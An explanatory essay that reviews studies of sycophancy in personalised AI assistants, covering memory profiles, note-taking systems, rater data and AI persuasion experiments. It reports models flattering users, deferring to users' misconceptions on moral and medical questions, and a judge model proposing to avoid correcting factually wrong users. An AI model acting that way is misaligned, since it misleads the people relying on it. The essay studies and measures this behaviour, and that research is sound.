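Suppose half of an assistant's users support a new tax and half oppose it, and that they give 8 out of 10 to an answer that takes their side, 7 to a balanced answer and 4 to one that takes the other side. If the assistant doesn't know a user's view, taking a side gets an average rating of 6, so the balanced answer does best. But if the user's profile includes their view, the assistant can get an 8 by repeating it. Eder and colleagues found that real users rate assistants that share their opinions slightly higher, so training on users' ratings could push an assistant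 towards repeating their views.

### When agreement is a fault

An assistant can agree too readily by praising a weak essay, excusing bad behaviour or accepting a false claim, such as a wrong dose of medicine. It can also explain a political question from the user's side without saying anything false. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls this "perspective sycophancy", and uses "agreement sycophancy" for responses that flatter or affirm too much. An assistant with memory can also go along with a user who refers to something it has no record of, a fault that *OP-Bench* (2026) includes in its tests.

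Agreeing with a user is often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy. Its judge model uses a label for the user's claim, such as valid, refuted, contested or a matter of faith, then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response fails only if it doesn't challenge a claim that needs challenging. Tests that don't check whether the claim needs challenging can mark a good answer as sycophantic because it pleases the user.

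### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". All ten came from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person was in the wrong.

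The models answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation, or with a memory profile that a model extracted from that conversation. The changes are in percentage points.

| | Sycophantic with no context | Change with the conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
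| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profile contains less information than the conversation, but it had a much larger effect on three of the models. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect matters more than the information. Some of the effect of conversations also does not depend on the user, since unrelated conversations of the same length without personal details raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

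Perspective sycophancy, by contrast, varied with how well the model could infer a student's politics from the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each suggested government policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each suggestion matched their own politics. Giving the models the conversation made no significant difference on average, but ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher when the model guessed the student's politics very accurately than when it couldn't tell at all. That is a modest increase, after only two weeks of messages that were mostly not about politics.

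### Kinder words or a changed position

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) distinguish how warmly a model responds from whether it gives up its position. They generated 500 personas from random combinations of age, income, personality and similar traits, then had nine models answer with and without a persona. A judge model compared the two answers, so a score of 50% means the persona made no difference.

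| Task | Quality compared | Answer with the persona had more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 66% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of how the user framed the problem | 27% |
| Conflicts where Reddit users blamed the person asking | Emotional validation | 64% |
| Conflicts where Reddit users blamed the person asking | Responsibility placed on the user | 50% |
| Debate with a user who disagrees | Openness to the user's view | 73% |

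Kelley and Riedl conclude that the effect of personalisation on agreement depends on the assistant's role. As an adviser, a model with a persona was kinder but questioned the user's assumptions more often, whereas it conceded more to the user as a debating partner.

The advice results are good evidence that a model can adapt its tone without changing its judgement. The debate result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge's instructions define openness as hedging, asking questions and acknowledging the other side, and the same study treats hedging as part of tone in the advice tasks.

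A better test is whether the model switches sides. Kelley and Riedl had one copy of Qwen3-235B defend a position for ten rounds against another copy. The defender didn't switch significantly more often when it was given a description of its opponent. It did switch more often when the opponent argued from invented personal experience, so the pressure came from the arguments rather than the description.

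They also tested models on 999 multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy, where the user said, "I strongly believe the answer is", followed by a wrong option. The user's claim reduced accuracy by about 14 to 15 percentage points on average, and adding a persona reduced it by only about one more point. Most models agreed with the wrong answer about equally often with and without the persona. However, these personas were random and contained no opinion about the question, which a real profile might well contain.

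### Misconceptions that survive in memory

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tests that case with a benchmark called MIST, built from 598 questions on science, medicine and morals. For each question, two language models generated an earlier conversation in which a user expressed a misconception. The model under test then received the question along with either the whole conversation or notes from one of three commercial memory systems. The researchers counted how often the model switched from a correct answer to the one that fitted the misconception. These are the results for GPT-5.2.

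| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Other models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

Bensal and colleagues trace most of the increase to extraction, the step that turns a conversation into short notes. Suppose Jean tells her assistant that decongestants are safe for people with heart trouble, and the assistant explains that they can raise blood pressure. A system that records only what users say might store "believes decongestants are safe for her heart". When she later asks what to take for a cold, the model receives her mistake without the correction.

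The differences between the systems support this explanation. On the moral questions, Mem0's rate was about the same whether the assistant had endorsed the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). Zep also keeps some of what the assistant said, and its rate dropped from 24.8% when the assistant had endorsed the misconception to 15.7% when it had criticised it. Mem0's rate fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction.

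Extraction is only part of the cause. When the researchers gave models the full conversation with the instructions normally used for memories, the sycophancy rate on the moral questions was 21.4%, compared with 12.6% under a minimal prompt. Replacing the conversation with extracted notes raised the rate to 31.2%. Telling a model that a text is a memory of the user seems to make it defer to the text, much as the instruction to personalise may have done in the student experiment.

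The moral results also need more careful interpretation than the scientific ones, because the user had stated a principle and some people want an assistant to respect their principles. The 41% therefore probably includes some deference that a user would call good tailoring. Going along with the user is still doubtful, since Bensal and colleagues used dilemmas on which there was strong agreement about the right action. A user's values don't change the answer to a chemistry question, and the increase there was two or three points.

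Memory can also correct a model. When the model's first answer was wrong and the user's stored belief was right, the model switched to the right answer 72 to 87% of the time on moral questions and 38 to 43% of the time on science questions.

### Whose profile it is

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a profile has an effect only when it describes the user. They generated 3,298 messages, each designed to get an assistant to agree with a particular invented user without good reason. Fourteen models responded to each message after different kinds of context. The long conversations in the table were about 32,000 tokens.

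| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| The person's own profile | +7.0 |
| Their profile, then a long conversation with them | +3.5 |
| Their profile, then a long conversation about maths and science | +2.4 |
| A long conversation with an invented person, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Another person's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about maths and science | −1.5 |

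This fits the multiple-choice results, where random personas made little difference. Personal details seem to increase agreement mainly when they support the user's claim. If someone says their novel is ready for publishers, a profile describing a creative-writing teacher makes the claim sound more plausible, but one describing a plumber doesn't.

The matched profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Together with GPT 5.1's results on the students' conversations, this suggests that developers can largely avoid the problem. How users expressed themselves mattered more than the profile. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who sounded closed to disagreement, compared with 14% for users who sounded open to it.

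The study also looked for the source of the habit in training, where a common explanation is that raters reward flattery. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The gap was a little smaller in Chatbot Arena and almost zero in Community Alignment. The gap was often widest where the user was right, and preferring agreement is reasonable in those cases. On false moral claims, however, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

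Using models as judges can also push assistants towards agreeing with users. Asked to write grading criteria for "social harmony", Claude Opus produced a rule to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values likely to encourage agreement and trained a small model on criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each one. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement from 36.9% to 39.9%. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

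These datasets pool many people's choices, so preferences for and against flattery partly cancel out. A reward model fitted to one person's comparisons would lose that protection, but none of these four studies tested such a model.

### One question, two users

Suppose Jean and Omar both ask, "Can the flu jab give me flu?" According to their profiles, Jean thinks last year's jab made her ill and the vaccine is useless, while Omar thinks the vaccine is perfect and side effects are a myth. The correct answer is that the injected vaccine contains no live virus, so it can't cause flu. It can cause a sore arm and a day or two of mild fever or aches, and it doesn't prevent every case.

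| | Answer for Jean | Answer for Omar | May it differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it cause flu? | No | No | No |
| Side effects | A sore arm, sometimes mild fever or aches | The same | No |
| Protection | Good but incomplete | The same | No |
| What comes first | Why she might have felt ill after the jab | That he could still catch flu | Yes |
| Wording | Plain, with an example from the bus depot | More technical, if he prefers that | Yes |

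A sycophantic assistant could mislead both of them without saying anything false. It could tell Jean only about the fever and the incomplete protection, and tell Omar only that the vaccine can't cause flu. So the answer also has to include the facts that the user would rather not hear.

An assistant should use facts about the user in its advice, but it should not treat the user's beliefs about the world as evidence. If Jean asks whether she should have the jab, the assistant should consider her age and heart condition, which strengthen the case for it. Her belief that the vaccine is useless should affect what the assistant explains, but not its judgement of whether the vaccine works. In the three-tier scheme of limits, the developer would set this rule, and users would still control wording and emphasis.

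A developer can check for this fault by reversing the belief in the profile and seeing whether the facts in the answer change. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, did something similar with questions that a model could answer without any personal information. When they reversed the user's stated preference, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. This figure may overstate how common the problem is, because that part of the study concentrated on questions that had already drawn sycophantic answers. On adapted maths, common-sense and knowledge questions, adding a profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3%. Models seem to stay fairly accurate on plain facts and to go wrong mainly when a question leaves room for interpretation.

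### What the remedies cost

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, the system with the worst results. One added a warning that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions. Another passed the assistant's side of the conversation to the note-taking software, which otherwise focused on the user's side. The third replaced the notes with a summary of the whole conversation, about as long as the notes. They used LoCoMo-MC10, a set of 1,986 multiple-choice questions about long conversations, to check whether these changes damaged memory.

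| | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Correct on the recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| With a warning | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's turns | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summary instead of notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summary is clearly the best of the three, although its rate on moral questions is still about twice that of the whole conversation. Only the warning made recall worse, by a small amount.

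Neither of the better methods is ready for a product. Passing on the assistant's turns tended to produce notes that attributed both the mistake and its correction to the user. Jean's profile might then say that she believes decongestants are both safe and dangerous. Bensal and colleagues suggest recording the two positions separately, which seems right, but they haven't tested it. Their summaries can't be updated, so old and new statements would accumulate and contradict each other over months of use. Recall is also only part of what makes memory useful, and they didn't measure whether answers based on summaries suit users as well as answers based on notes.

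Wang and colleagues tried having the model consider whether it needed the profile and memories before answering. This almost entirely stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from bringing up irrelevant personal details, but it was less effective against sycophancy. On a scale where 100 means no drift towards the user's views, GPT-5.4-mini scored 99.5 without personal information, 20.3 with a profile and memories, and 48.0 after reflecting. Reflection also did little to broaden the advice. Without personal information, the model mentioned 87% of the options that would have been useful to the user, compared with 39% with a profile and memories and 45% after reflecting.

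A simpler approach would be to leave out the profile whenever a question has a single correct answer, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest something close to this. But Jean would then lose the plain wording she likes. A developer could avoid that by storing the user's opinions separately from their style preferences and facts about their life, and withholding only the opinions.

### Whether personal data makes persuasion stronger

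An assistant that agrees with Jean leaves her opinions unchanged. A campaign or a company might want to use her profile to change them, but the largest experiment so far suggests that the profile would add little. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported on 76,977 people in the UK who discussed political issues with one of 19 models, all instructed to change the person's mind. Without personal information, the models shifted opinions by an average of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale.

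Using personal information made the models 0.43 points more persuasive. The researchers tried putting participants' opinions and reasons in the prompt, training models on personal data, and using a personalised reward model to choose the most persuasive responses. No method added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

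The comparison may understate the effect of adaptation, because even a model with no profile could respond to what the participant wrote. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions by 2.9 points more than a fixed message did. But PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which neither personalised messages nor interactive chats did better than a single generic message.

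Some well-known results suggest otherwise. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. That doesn't show how much the information helped, since GPT-4 may argue better than most people without it. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes how easily such results can mislead. In three earlier experiments by another team, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy, but the difference wasn't significant when that team added a control group without personalised answers.

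Yazan and colleagues ran an experiment on a subject nobody had an opinion about yet, a flood barrier for an invented city. Their 407 participants read experts' advice to set aside money for risks, then talked to an assistant that argued against it. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, but some explained them with examples from the participant's job or hobbies, and some added praise and emojis. The plain version was the most persuasive. Adapting the examples or adding warmth made the assistant less persuasive, and combining them did no better than the plain version. The assistant told participants it was using their background, which may have put them off. With every version, most people who had first accepted the experts' budget then rejected it.

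Personalising a message badly can be worse than not personalising it. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), appeals written for the reader raised more in donations than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals written for a different kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

These experiments mostly involved a single message or a short conversation, so they are weak evidence about assistants that people have confided in for months. *Tailored to you* comes a little closer, because its 992 participants discussed relationships with an assistant on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the assistant seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information. But that assistant gave advice and wasn't trying to change anyone's mind.
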